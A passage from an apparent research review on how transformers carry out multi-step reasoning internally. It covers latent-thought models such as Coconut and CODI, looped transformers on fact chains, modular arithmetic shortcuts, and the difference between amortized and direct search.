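| Modulo 6, after × 3 + 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Modulo 6, after a further × 2 + 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Modulo 5, after × 3 + 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Modulo 5, after a further × 2 + 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |

If a chain of arithmetic modulo 6 ends in × 3 and × 2, a network can find the answer without using any earlier step. Multiplying by x modulo m maps each group of d values to the same result, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and m. If m is prime and x is not zero modulo m, d is 1, so different values give different results. The answer then depends on every input, however long the chain.

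With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers map different values to the same result, and 93% of long chains have at least one of these among their last three multipliers. The network can therefore often reach the right answer by tracking the early inputs roughly and the last few carefully. With prime moduli, accuracy collapsed and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. The table gives percentages, and accuracy is measured over chains of up to 32 inputs.

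| Modulus | Multipliers that merge values | CODI | Trained only on answers | Writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 = 2⁴ × 3 | 66 | 91 | 46 | 100 |
| 45 = 3² × 5 | 45 | 67 | 40 | 100 |
| 50 = 2 × 5² | 59 | 44 | 26 | 100 |
| 49 = 7² | 13 | 20 | 9 | 100 |
| 46 = 2 × 23 | 51 | 17 | 6 | 94 |
| 41 (prime) | 0 | 9 | 5 | 100 |

Accuracy depends on how much values merge as well as how often, as the results for the moduli 45 and 46 show. For 46, almost all the multipliers that merge values are even. The first even multiplier merges values in pairs and later ones merge nothing more, so the answer's remainder modulo 23 still depends on the whole chain. For 45, a few multiples of 3 and 5 are enough to remove all dependence on earlier values. This difference supports the general idea of compression.

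However, the order of these moduli by accuracy is the same for the network trained only on answers. Merging makes the task easier with or without latent thoughts, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone what the vectors do. A model can ignore early inputs and still be exact if later steps have erased their effect. Otherwise, ignoring them is a shortcut, and CODI's accuracy of 44% at modulus 50 is low enough that many of its errors could come from it.

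To test whether the effect was specific to multiplication, Liang and Pan replaced the formula with eight fixed lookup tables that each map 50 states to new states. Some tables keep all states distinct, and others merge some of them. On five-step chains, the network showed every intermediate value when all the tables merged states, only the last value with a mixture of tables, and none when no table merged states. On chains of two to four steps, it showed the intermediate values even when no table merged states.

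Compression therefore changes the chain length at which the steps disappear, so there is no fixed limit. With a prime modulus of 41, the steps were missing even from two-step chains. The evidence that they disappear comes largely from the logit lens and probes, which can miss values, and all these networks were small.

### How much the answer depends on the vectors

On ordinary benchmarks, a model may not need its latent thoughts at all. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) stopped GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI after zero to five of their six latent vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. On GSM8K, they reached their final answer after about half to two-thirds of the vectors, while a model that wrote out its steps needed nearly all of its written steps.

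Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, 2026) removed all the vectors from similar GPT-2 models and added two controls. The first follows Coconut's training schedule but reads learned tokens that are the same for every problem, so nothing is fed back into the model. The second is a Coconut model that sometimes trained on examples from a different stage of the schedule. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

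| Model | With vectors or tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut's drop to 7.7% is weaker evidence that it needs its latent thoughts than it first appears. GPT-2 reaches more than twice that accuracy when trained only on answers, so removing the vectors must also disrupt Coconut in other ways. The vectors were always present at the end of Coconut's training, so removing them gives the model inputs unlike those it was last trained on.

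The mixed-stage model did better without its latent thoughts. This is probably because the first stage of Coconut's schedule has written steps and no latent thoughts, so removing the thoughts may prompt the model to write out its steps. It scored 39.1% without them, close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write out its steps.

A fairer comparison uses a model trained to answer both with and without latent thoughts. In one such model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, latent thoughts raised accuracy from 36.7% to 41.6% on GSM8K and from 67.8% to 83.3% on MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems. They made no real difference on commonsense questions. So latent thoughts help with arithmetic, but much of CODI's gain over answer-only training probably comes from training the same weights on written steps.

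Larger models seem to depend less on their latent thoughts. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI in models of three to eight billion parameters. Removing every latent thought changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. They conclude that the early latent thoughts are critical, but nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same without any.

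*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) also examines two further methods, which supervise the latent steps more strongly. Using GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it reports shortcut behaviour to varying degrees in all four methods.

A model that gives the same answer without its latent thoughts may still use them when they are present. Aswal and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by running a model on one question while replacing all its latent thoughts with those from another. In Coconut, CODI and the mixed-stage model, this brought back the other question's output more fully than restoring that question's hidden states did. The mixed-stage model therefore uses its latent thoughts even though it can answer without them. Aswal and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how strongly a model uses its latent thoughts, because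 a yes-or-no test misses such cases.

### Changing one vector at a time

If each vector held one step and passed its result to the next, damaging one should disrupt those after it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by setting single vectors to zero in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3. On GSM8K, several of these models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, depending on which vector was zeroed. On commonsense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. Coconut generally changed more answers than CODI, and stronger base models changed fewer.

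Li and colleagues zeroed a step and measured how much this changed the answer's probabilities, read out at each later step. In models that wrote out their steps, the strongest effect usually fell on the next step. In the latent models it often fell further ahead, and in Coconut, zeroing an early vector frequently had its strongest effect at the last one. This is evidence against a simple chain of one step per vector, but it does not rule out intermediate values, because a sum worked out early may not matter until the end, like the 8 in the team problem. A zero vector is also unlike anything the model normally reads, so zeroing may have changed some answers by disrupting the model in general.

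Chang and colleagues instead moved whole sequences of latent thoughts from one problem to another. This changed 2.5% of answers, while moving written steps changed 95%. They interpret the result as a transfer of reasoning plans, because the moved latent thoughts shifted the output towards the other problem's answer in 48% of cases. Chance would give about 50% if shifts towards and away from that answer were equally likely.

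Chang and colleagues' targeted edits had larger effects. Shifting an early vector in the direction that most favoured the correct answer changed 24% of answers. The vector can therefore influence the output, but because the edit takes its direction from the answer, it is weak evidence of what the vector held beforehand. They also used their findings to adjust the vectors during normal use, which produced small but consistent accuracy gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points across the models and tasks.

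In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make a more sweeping claim about unreliable internal computation. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an ordinary model without latent thoughts, on 500 GSM8K problems. It answered 61% correctly, and they classify 81.6% of those correct answers as products of inconsistent internal paths.

The classification depends on a score and cut-offs that Sahoo and colleagues devised. They pick out the quarter of the model's layers where the size of the hidden states changes most, and part of the score compares the number of those layers with the number of steps in the problem. A 28-layer model always has seven such layers, whatever it computes. The 81.6% is therefore very weak evidence that the model reached its answers by unsound methods.

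### Reading a whole solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked for complete solutions in the latent thoughts. They took the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at each vector and searched backwards from the answer. For a final step of 30 + 40 = 70, both 30 and 40 had to appear before the 70, and the numbers that produced them had to appear even earlier or in the question. The table gives the percentage of problems in which they found a known correct solution.

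| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers, two steps | Right answers, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 93 | 36 | 99 | 38 |
| CODI | 71 | 24 | 85 | 20 |

As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions borrowed from other problems. Even when they looked for five borrowed solutions, they found any of them in at most 7% of correctly answered problems. They conclude that when the models answer correctly, they mostly follow the expected solution.

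But the high figures come mainly from short problems. In a two-step problem, the question supplies every number except one, so the search succeeds if a single intermediate value appears among about sixty tokens. The five-step figures cover only 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI. The control is also lenient, because numbers from an unrelated problem are unlikely to appear anyway. Merin could read both the sum and the difference of two numbers from a model that needed only the sum. A stricter control would therefore search for unneeded sums and products of the question's own numbers.

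Another difficulty is that Aswal and colleagues found intermediate values with the lens more often in their fixed-token control than in CODI, although the control feeds nothing back and is much less accurate. They also tested whether each vector matched the step in the same position, and in every model the match fell sharply for later steps. This test is stricter than it needs to be, since it would count the 8 in the third vector and the 16 in the fifth as misses.

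The fixed tokens work much like filler. Intermediate values can evidently appear at such positions even when no vector is fed back into the model, so finding these values in CODI's latent thoughts does not show that the model computes each step from the previous vector.

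## Whether the learned computation extends to longer problems

A network that computes each step from the previous value should be able to repeat the step more times than its training problems required, so longer problems can test whether it has learned a procedure or a set of familiar patterns. Lin and colleagues' fixed-order network passed a mild version of this test, with high accuracy on problems one or two steps longer than any in its training data. Most networks do worse, though learning a shortcut is only one possible reason.

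### Layers, positions and training

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, regardless of problem length. If each step needs the result of the one before, and a layer can complete at most one step, a 12-layer network cannot follow a chain of 13 steps in a single forward pass. A step often takes more than one layer. Wang and colleagues' standard network used eight layers for two lookups, and Yu attributed Mistral 7B's failure on five-step problems to a shortage of layers. A network that fails on longer problems may therefore have learned the step correctly but have too few layers to repeat it enough times.

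This argument does not apply if the network can combine steps in pairs, as Liu and colleagues showed for many automata. Five rounds of pairing are then enough for 32 steps. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can add T numbers modulo n with a number of layers proportional to log T. The width it needs does not depend on T but grows with the sum of the modulus's prime-power factors, which is 4 + 3 = 7 for modulus 12 and 11 for modulus 11. A lack of layers is therefore a less plausible explanation for failure on a long sum than for failure on a long chain of arbitrary lookups.

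*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) describes a problem as a graph in which each node is a value and the arrows show which values it depends on. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. A model that writes out its steps needs a number of steps proportional to the size, because it writes one value at a time. A looped transformer, or a model with latent thoughts, needs a number of iterations proportional to the depth, because it can compute all the values at one level together. Adding 16 numbers in pairs takes 15 additions but only four rounds, so it would need about 15 written steps or four loops. Following a chain of 15 lookups takes 15 written steps or 15 loops, because each lookup depends on the previous one.

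Xu and Sato also compare how looping and written steps scale with the input length n. A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Running it for about log n loops lets it solve problems that need circuits of depth log n, but writing log n steps does not. Written steps have an advantage when the model picks its tokens at random, because it can then estimate by sampling some quantities that, under standard assumptions, a deterministic latent process cannot compute efficiently.

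The theorems describe what a large enough network could compute, and they allow a different network for each input length. They therefore do not establish whether a network trained on short problems will solve long ones.

Even with enough layers, training may not find the steps. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small networks the arrows of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asked which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. Training covered 1 to 15 hops. Because 15 hops forward lead to the same node as one hop back, no question requires more than eight steps. At the researchers' standard learning rate of 0.001, no network that applied eight or fewer layers solved the task, and few that applied 16 did. The table shows how many of five runs solved it with 32 layer applications.

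| Learning rate | Four layers looped eight times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary network could solve the task at a lower learning rate, so it had enough layers. On a 32-node cycle, where 15 hops do take 15 steps, the ordinary network never got past the first hop in three runs. The looped network solved up to six hops in one run and at most one hop in the others, even though it applied about two layers for every step in the longest chain.

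Successful networks can use their layers very differently. On four-hop questions, the looped network had the answer by layer 16, and a probe could read successive nodes a few layers apart. In the ordinary network, the probe found nothing beyond the starting node in the first 25 layers, then found all three intermediate nodes and the answer between layers 26 and 30. Sesodia and colleagues probed only the position just before the answer, so they may have missed computation in earlier layers at other positions. Still, the number of layers is only a rough guide to how many steps a network can carry out.

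A network may also fail on longer problems because of how it represents word order. Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the text, so a network trained on at most 12 tokens has not trained the vector for position 13. Kohli and colleagues used position vectors for their two-hop questions but left them out for longer chains, because networks without them generalized better in pilot tests. A network without position vectors can still determine the order, because the computation at each token uses only that token and the ones before it.

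### Multiplying longer numbers

Deng and colleagues' 2024 multiplication results look at first like evidence that internalized steps extend to longer problems. The table gives GPT-2 Small's accuracy in percent.

| Digits in each factor | Tokens in the written solution | Trained only on answers | Stepwise internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 74 | 1 | 95 |
| 7 | 148 | 0 | 95 |
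| 9 | 246 | 0 | 99 |

However, each network was trained and tested on numbers of a single length. The results show that the training method still works as the numbers get longer, but not that a network trained on nine-digit numbers could multiply ten-digit ones.

The results show that a long written solution need not require a deep network, since the solution grew more than fivefold while the network kept its 12 layers. In Xu and Sato's terms, multiplication has a large size but a modest depth, because a network can compute the products of single digits in parallel. The network also writes the answer one digit at a time, starting with the lowest, and uses a new forward pass for each digit, so it has up to 18 passes for a nine-digit multiplication.

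On eleven-digit problems, GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps. When Deng and colleagues removed only some of the written steps, the model was still over 70% accurate and ran four times as fast as with all of them. They attribute the limit to the model's capacity, but the training method is also unstable, so the model may have been large enough for a full solution that training did not find.

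Ordinary transformers that answer directly, such as the GPT-3 model that Dziri and colleagues trained, have done poorly on problem sizes not seen in training. Wei's tiny network generalized to far longer numbers, but it was trained on every intermediate state and could run for as many steps as the numbers required.

A model can also extend multiplication far beyond its training examples when it has help from outside its hidden states. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports on state space models that could use tools as they worked. These models read text one token at a time while updating a memory of fixed size. After training on multiplications in which the first factor had up to 20 digits, they remained accurate up to 1,000 digits, the largest size tested. When trained on at most five or ten digits, they extended less reliably but improved with further training.

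*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) describes earlier findings that models with written reasoning also get sharply worse when a problem needs more steps than the training problems did. The drop is therefore not unique to implicit reasoning, and a simple shortage of layers cannot explain it in models that write out their steps.

### Chains of facts longer than those in training

Looped transformers make a better test because they can run for more loops when a problem has more steps. Kohli and colleagues trained them on a graph with 200 entities, 10 relations and 2,000 single facts. Each question names a starting entity and a list of relations that the network must follow in order. Each relation leads from different entities to different entities, so an error at any step changes the answer unless a later error cancels it.

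Training started with single facts and two-hop questions. Whenever the network reached 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length, the researchers added questions with one more hop, stopping when it could no longer do so. A block of four layers that always ran six times learned to answer questions of up to 13 hops, and one that always ran eight times got to 16. When the number of loops varied between two and eight from batch to batch, the network got to 22.

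The network with varying loops needed over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, but each additional hop up to 22 took fewer than 8,000 steps to reach at least 90% accuracy. A network already trained on 20 hops exceeded 90% on 21-hop questions after as few as 50 steps of training on those questions alone. This pattern fits a network that has learned a reusable step and needs only small adjustments to repeat it once more.

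With the same number of loops as in training, the networks struggled on chains longer than those they had learned. Running more loops than in training raised the limit from 13 hops to 17 for the six-loop network and from 16 to 24 for the eight-loop network, but did not help networks trained with four or fewer loops. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers learned longer chains than a four-layer one, but shorter chains than looped networks that applied the same number of layers. They did not generalize to chains longer than those in training.

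The eight-loop network was trained on longer chains than the six-loop network, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the number of loops. Kohli and colleagues therefore trained several networks only on chains of up to 12 hops. With extra loops, the six-loop network reached 14 hops, while the eight-loop network and the one with varying loops both reached 19.

Beyond a certain point, further loops make the answer worse. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the correct entity and its strongest competitor. The gap grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, even on easy questions. Longer chains had lower peaks, so a smaller drop was enough for a wrong answer to overtake the correct one. The gap shrank more slowly in the network trained with a varying number of loops. Feeding the question back in at every loop, which helps in other settings, did not solve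 the problem.

Letting the network stop early helped. A common rule stops it when the output hardly changes from one loop to the next, but this often happened too soon, because the output could be stable while still uncertain. Kohli and colleagues also required the output to be confident, and the number of loops then rose with the length of the chain.

These results depend on the network's starting weights. In the main experiments, each block started out passing its input through unchanged. With ordinary random starting weights, five runs of a five-loop network ranged from no gain with extra loops to a clear gain, and several got worse with too many loops.

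In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) retested two of Kohli and colleagues' networks and trained three more of each kind. They used 750 questions for each length from 2 to 25 hops, and ran the networks for up to ten loops. The table shows the longest chains that individual networks solved with at least 80% accuracy.

| Loops in training | Longest chain in training | Longest chain solved |
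|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 13 | 14–17 |
| 2 to 8 | 13 | 16–17 |
| 2 to 8 | 19 | 24–25 |
| 2 to 8 | 22 | 25 |

The test stopped at 25 hops, so the limits in the last two rows may be too low. The networks that always ran six loops in training did not improve on average beyond seven loops and got slightly worse at nine. Those trained further with a varying number of loops improved with every added loop up to the tenth. But the two methods differed little when the networks had trained on chains of the same length. Varying the number of loops seems to help mainly by letting a network learn longer chains during training.

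To check whether a network uses the intermediate entities, Massoli and colleagues also gave one of the six-loop networks ten-hop questions and probed it after each loop. The probe could typically read the first entity in the chain after one loop, the first three after two, the first five after three and the first eight after four. The first loop thus covers one hop, and each of the next three loops covers two or three hops.

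The researchers found the furthest entity in the chain that they could read from the hidden state, and replaced only the part of the state that identifies it. The replacement came from a question with a different start but the same remaining relations. After one more loop, the next two entities usually matched the replacement, while the fourth was almost unaffected. The network's final answer was the one implied by the replacement in 79% to 97% of cases, compared with 10% to 21% for random replacements of the same size. When the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity by another route, the network kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. This is strong evidence that the network works through the chain, although these questions had ten hops, fewer than the 13 in its training.

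### How looped networks carry a value past the training length

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, ran such interventions on chains longer than those in training. They compared two looped designs with three shared layers and no position vectors. They trained both on questions of up to 12 tokens (a starting entity and at most 11 relations) and computed the loss only on the final answer.

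In the matched design, the number of loops equals the number of tokens in the question. The network receives the question again at every loop and gives its answer at a marker placed after the last relation. In the decoupled design, which follows Kohli and colleagues, the network receives the question once, runs for a number of loops that does not depend on the question's length, and gives its answer at a blank position at the end. The designs also differ in other details, so the number of loops may not explain the differences in their results.

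In the matched design, the logit lens showed the next entity at the end marker after every loop, even on 15-token questions, and almost never at the relations. The marker's attention also moved along the question by one relation per loop. The network therefore reads the next relation in each loop and replaces the entity held at the marker with the result.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the marker's state with the marker's state from another question. If the marker supplies the entity, the network should apply the original question's next relation to the other question's entity. It did so in 94% of cases at hop 11, the last hop in its training range, and in 95% at hop 14.

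The network also needs to keep track of which relation comes next. Liang and colleagues found that a relation's hidden state changes once the network has used it. In 20-token questions, they replaced the fourteenth relation's state with the one it has two loops later, after use. The network then tended to skip to the following relation, and its accuracy at finding the correct next entity at hop 14 fell from 93.8% to 9.4%.

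They then added a fixed vector to the replaced state. This vector was the average difference between a relation's state when the network needs that relation and its state after use, measured at hops 5 to 11 and rescaled to a typical length. Accuracy returned to 93.8%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4%. A signal measured within the training range therefore controls the same choice on problems longer than those in training, as expected if the network repeats one procedure.

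In the decoupled design, the first intermediate entity appears at the first relation in the question, the next at the second relation, and so on, advancing one or two positions per loop. In 14-hop questions, the correct entities at hops 12 and 13 had average probabilities of 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.95 to 1.00 at earlier hops. When the researchers replaced the hidden state at the fifth relation with that from a question with a different starting entity, the network gave the answer implied by the replacement 73% of the time. Replacing the state at the twelfth relation changed the next entity as predicted 56% of the time. These swaps move whole hidden states, so they may carry over more than the entity.

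An entity can also remain readable after the network can no longer use it. Liang and colleagues copied the entity from the second relation to a later position, where the network should combine it with the next relation. With a newly computed copy, the network gave the correct next entity a probability of 0.65. With a copy taken five loops later, that probability was 0.04, although the original entity could still be read from the copy 97% of the time. Adding a fixed vector to the older copy, again the average difference between the two kinds of state, raised the probability to 0.70. The older copy held the right value in an unsuitable form, like the mismatched bridge entities that Fu and colleagues corrected.

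### Why both designs fail on very long chains

Both designs fail on long enough problems. The matched network answered 100% of 12-token questions correctly, 70.3% of 20-token ones and 1.6% of 30-token ones. Even with the best number of loops for each length, the decoupled network's accuracy fell from 97% on 11 hops to 41% on 19 and 3% on 29. On 19-hop questions, running it for 30 loops instead of 15 lowered its accuracy from 41% to 23%.

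A lack of depth cannot explain the matched network's failure, because it ran one loop for every token. Nor can untrained position vectors, because it had none. If hₖ is the chance that the first error occurs at hop k, given that every earlier hop was correct, the chance of getting through K hops without an error is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K).

Accuracy fell from 70.3% after 19 hops to 1.6% after 29, which is more than errors at a constant rate per hop would add up to. An accuracy of 70.3% after 19 hops corresponds to an error rate of about 1.8% per hop, which would give an accuracy of about 58% after 29 hops. Individual hops therefore became much less reliable in longer questions.

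Liang and colleagues traced much of this to the end marker. They paired 30-token questions with versions that stopped after 20 tokens. At hops 12 to 19, the network found the right entity 84.0% of the time in the short versions and 5.5% in the long ones. The relations at those hops had identical hidden states in both versions, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Only the marker could attend to the extra relations. When the researchers replaced the marker's state in the long version with its state from the short one just before each hop, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The extra relations had evidently disrupted earlier hops in the chain.

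The signal that separates used from unused relations also fades. The gap between them, measured along the direction that distinguishes them within the training range, stayed near 28 up to hop 15, then fell to 16 at hop 21 and 9 at hop 23. As this gap shrinks, the network is more likely to retrieve the wrong relation, even if it still has the right entity.

In the decoupled design, the average peak probability of the correct intermediate entity fell from 0.98 at hop 5 to 0.71 at hop 16. Later hops were also less reliable when the current entity was clear, so this growing uncertainty does not account for the whole decline. Among questions where the correct entity at hop 5 reached a probability of at least 0.8, the correct entity at hop 6 reached 1.00 on average. Among questions that met the same threshold at hop 16, the average at hop 17 was 0.78.

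The copied entity from the second relation gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers could insert the same corrected state at different points in a 29-hop question. The table shows the highest average probability that the model then assigned to the correct result at the next position.

| Position of the copied entity | Probability of the correct next entity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70* |
| 8 | 0.64 |
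| 11 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 14 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.12 |

*Measured in an 11-hop question.

The inserted state was always the same, so the decline must come from the rest of the network's state, which becomes less able to carry out the step.

Neither design reliably recovers from an error. The matched network overwrites the entity at the marker with each hop, so it has no earlier value to return to. In 20-token and 30-token questions, it sometimes gave a correct entity after its first mistake, but Liang and colleagues found no lasting recovery. The decoupled network keeps earlier entities at their own positions, but those entities soon lose the form the next step needs. When the researchers disturbed one position during a single loop, the average probability of the correct next entity stayed at or below 0.04 in the remaining loops, compared with a peak of 0.78 without the disturbance.

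Within the training range and somewhat beyond it, the networks carried out a sound step and used its results, so these failures don't show that they had learned a shortcut. They had not learned to keep the step reliable over many more repetitions, and training on final answers to short questions does little to teach this.

### Right answers on longer problems without the steps

Success on longer problems can be misleading too. Before settling on their final data, Kohli and colleagues used a graph in which different entities could lead to the same one through the same relation. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops in this graph did well even on 80 hops, which looked like very deep reasoning.

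The researchers took a 60-hop question and replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from another question. The replacements with the strongest effects were mostly at the last few relations. When several entities lead to the same entity, a chain loses information about where it started, so after many hops the last relations can almost determine the answer by themselves. A network that uses only the end of the question can then answer an 80-hop question as easily as a 40-hop one.

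Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by creating data in which no relation leads from two different entities to the same one. In the main experiments on this data, no network learned chains longer than 22 hops in training, although the researchers had prepared questions of up to 40 hops.

Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic. Each step in their chains multiplies by a new number and adds 1, as in Liang and Pan's experiments with latent thoughts. With a composite modulus, later steps often erase the effect of early ones, but with a prime modulus only multiplication by zero does.

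The matched design extended to longer chains for all five composite moduli tested, but for only one of the three primes, 11. The decoupled design did so for several composite moduli and none of the primes. Both designs therefore did best on composite moduli, where the early steps are easiest to leave out of the computation.

The hidden states support the same conclusion. In the matched design, the logit lens showed a much more complete sequence of intermediate values for modulus 11 than for modulus 50, where the values became clear mainly near the end. In the decoupled design, many intermediate values were weak or missing even when the final answers on composite moduli were correct. The lens can miss values, but it found them in the matched design when the task required them, so a failure of the lens is a less likely explanation for the missing values.

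Longer problems are therefore a good test of whether a model repeats a step, but only if every step can still change the answer. The chains of up to 25 hops that Massoli and colleagues used meet this condition, so the results on them are better evidence of step-by-step computation than the earlier success on 80 hops.

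## Whether internalized reasoning replaces search or moves it inside the model

A looped network that follows a chain of facts never has to choose between options, because only one entity is correct at each hop. In planning a route or a chess move, several options are open at each point, and some lead nowhere. Search here means generating such alternatives and comparing them. A model that writes out its reasoning can search in its text by trying an option, reaching a dead end and going back. When training removes the text, the model may continue to search in its hidden states, or it may have learned to predict the result without searching.

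### Direct and amortized optimization

Statisticians have a pair of terms that helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose x is some data and θ is an unknown quantity to estimate from it. Direct optimization solves each problem from scratch:

θ* = argmin_θ KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)].

Here p is a probability model of the data and the unknown quantity, q is an approximate distribution for θ, and KL measures the mismatch between them. The solution θ* is the value that makes the mismatch smallest. Amortized optimization starts from a collection of problems with known solutions and trains a function f, with adjustable weights φ, to reproduce them:

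φ* = argmin_φ E[L(θ*, f(x; φ))].

L is the error on one problem and E is the average over the collection. The answer to a new problem x is f(x; φ*), which takes one evaluation of f. The method is called "amortized" because training does the computation needed to find solutions in advance and spreads it over all later uses.

A chess engine that explores a tree of possible moves before each turn optimizes directly, while a network that has learned from millions of positions to pick a good move immediately has amortized the search. Many systems do both. In AlphaGo, a network proposes promising moves and a tree search examines them.

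AI safety researchers took up the distinction because the two kinds of optimizer might fail differently. Given enough computing time, a direct optimizer can find a solution unlike any it has produced before, while an amortized optimizer should stay close to the solutions in its training data. Some researchers also argued that ordinary neural networks are poorly suited to direct optimization because they have a fixed number of layers and cannot loop or branch.

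Critics replied that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization requires, and that a language model does loop, because each token it writes goes back in as input. They also found the first formula awkward for planning, where a* = argmin_a L(a, x) would be enough for an action a with loss L. A deeper objection is that the amortized formula describes how training obtains a function but doesn't specify what the function does when it runs. A network could fit a collection of solved problems by learning to search, but behaviour that looks goal-directed may also come from learned habits without any search.

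A network that learned to search might also be a learned optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A network that compares alternatives without explicitly representing an objective could therefore search without being an optimizer.

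Amortized search and relocated search differ in what a model does at run time when it answers without written steps. In amortized search, training has turned the results of search into a direct mapping from problem to answer, so the model does not search when it runs. In relocated search, the model still generates and compares alternatives, but in its hidden states.

### Finding a path in a tree

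A tree that branches in two at every node, down to a depth of six, has 2⁶ = 64 end points. Given a list of the connections and the name of one end point, the model must find the path to it from the top, which consists of six left or right turns.

If every training problem uses the same tree, with its end points numbered 0 to 63 from left to right, a network can learn a direct mapping from the number to the path. The mapping converts the number to binary and reads 0 as left and 1 as right. End point 37 is 100101, so the path is right, left, left, right, left, right. This method always gives the correct path on that tree without exploring other branches.

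A network could instead expand every branch at once. After the first round it holds 2 nodes, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 64, and it keeps the branch that contains the target.

The model could also rely on a rule of thumb, such as taking the branch mentioned closest to the target in the question. A rule that picks correctly at 90% of turns would get about 53% of six-turn paths right (0.9⁶).

A tree also allows an easier method. Each node has only one parent, so a network can start at the target and trace the path back to the top with six lookups.

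| Method | Computation at run time | What the hidden states should hold | Unfamiliar graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping | One conversion | The right path only | Fails if the nodes are renumbered or reconnected |
| Expanding all branches | Up to six rounds | Nodes on wrong branches too | Works, up to the depth the network can reach |
| Rule of thumb | A quick choice at each fork | The cue, and perhaps a score for each option | Fails where the cue misleads |
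| Tracing back | Six lookups in sequence | The right path only, from the target up | Works on other trees, but not where nodes have several parents |

Expanding all branches is relocated search, and the direct mapping is amortized search. Tracing back is neither, because it moves a real computation into the hidden states without comparing alternatives. Experiments on trees are therefore weak evidence about search. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes six-layer networks that learned to find paths in binary trees by repeating a mechanism in each layer, which need not involve any alternatives. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) makes a similar point about theory. Most proofs that training can produce path-finding concern trees, where at most one path joins two nodes. Directed graphs with cycles and dead ends are harder because a searcher has to remember where it has been and decide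 when to turn back.

Multiplication and fact chains, like tracing back, offer no alternatives to choose between. The product of 3 and 5 is 15, and each entity and relation in these experiments leads to a single next entity. When researchers find these intermediate values in the hidden states and show that the answer depends on them, they have good evidence that computation moved inside the model, but no evidence that search did. Telling whether training replaces search or moves it inside requires tasks where a solver could choose the wrong option.

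### A search that training had already finished

Wang and colleagues built such a task by making their comparison problems harder. For an attribute such as age, the training data gave the values for about 900 of the 1,000 entities but not for the rest. It also included comparisons between the two groups. In the test, the network had to compare two entities whose ages it had never seen.

Suppose Ann and Ben are two of these entities. The training data might show that Ann is younger than Carl, that Carl is 5 and Dora is 9, and that Dora is younger than Ben. It follows that Ann is younger than Ben, but a solver has to pick out Carl and Dora to work this out. Each entity in a test question appeared in more than 50 facts on average, so there are roughly 2,500 pairs to consider, and the question's wording doesn't indicate which pair is the right one.

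A small transformer, trained long after it had fit its training data, got 99.3% of these questions right. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in their prompts, scored between 11% and 37%, and guessing would score 33%. Gemini did worst when it wrote out its reasoning, because it usually searched for a while and then concluded that the question had no answer. The two larger models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

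The small network succeeded without searching through pairs because it had worked out most of the missing ages during training, although no example stated them. A person who is older than a 6-year-old and younger than an 8-year-old must be 7, and the dozens of comparisons for each person often left only one possible age. At run time, the network looked up two ages and compared them, using the same circuit as on the simpler comparison task.

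This is a clear case of amortized search. The network looked up two stored ages instead of searching through thousands of pairs, and its answers were still right. During training, gradient descent adjusted the stored ages until they fitted the data, without trying out chains of comparisons one by one. However, the method should work only for entities whose comparisons were in the training data, because a new person described in a prompt would have no stored age to look up.

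### Whether latent thoughts explore several paths at once

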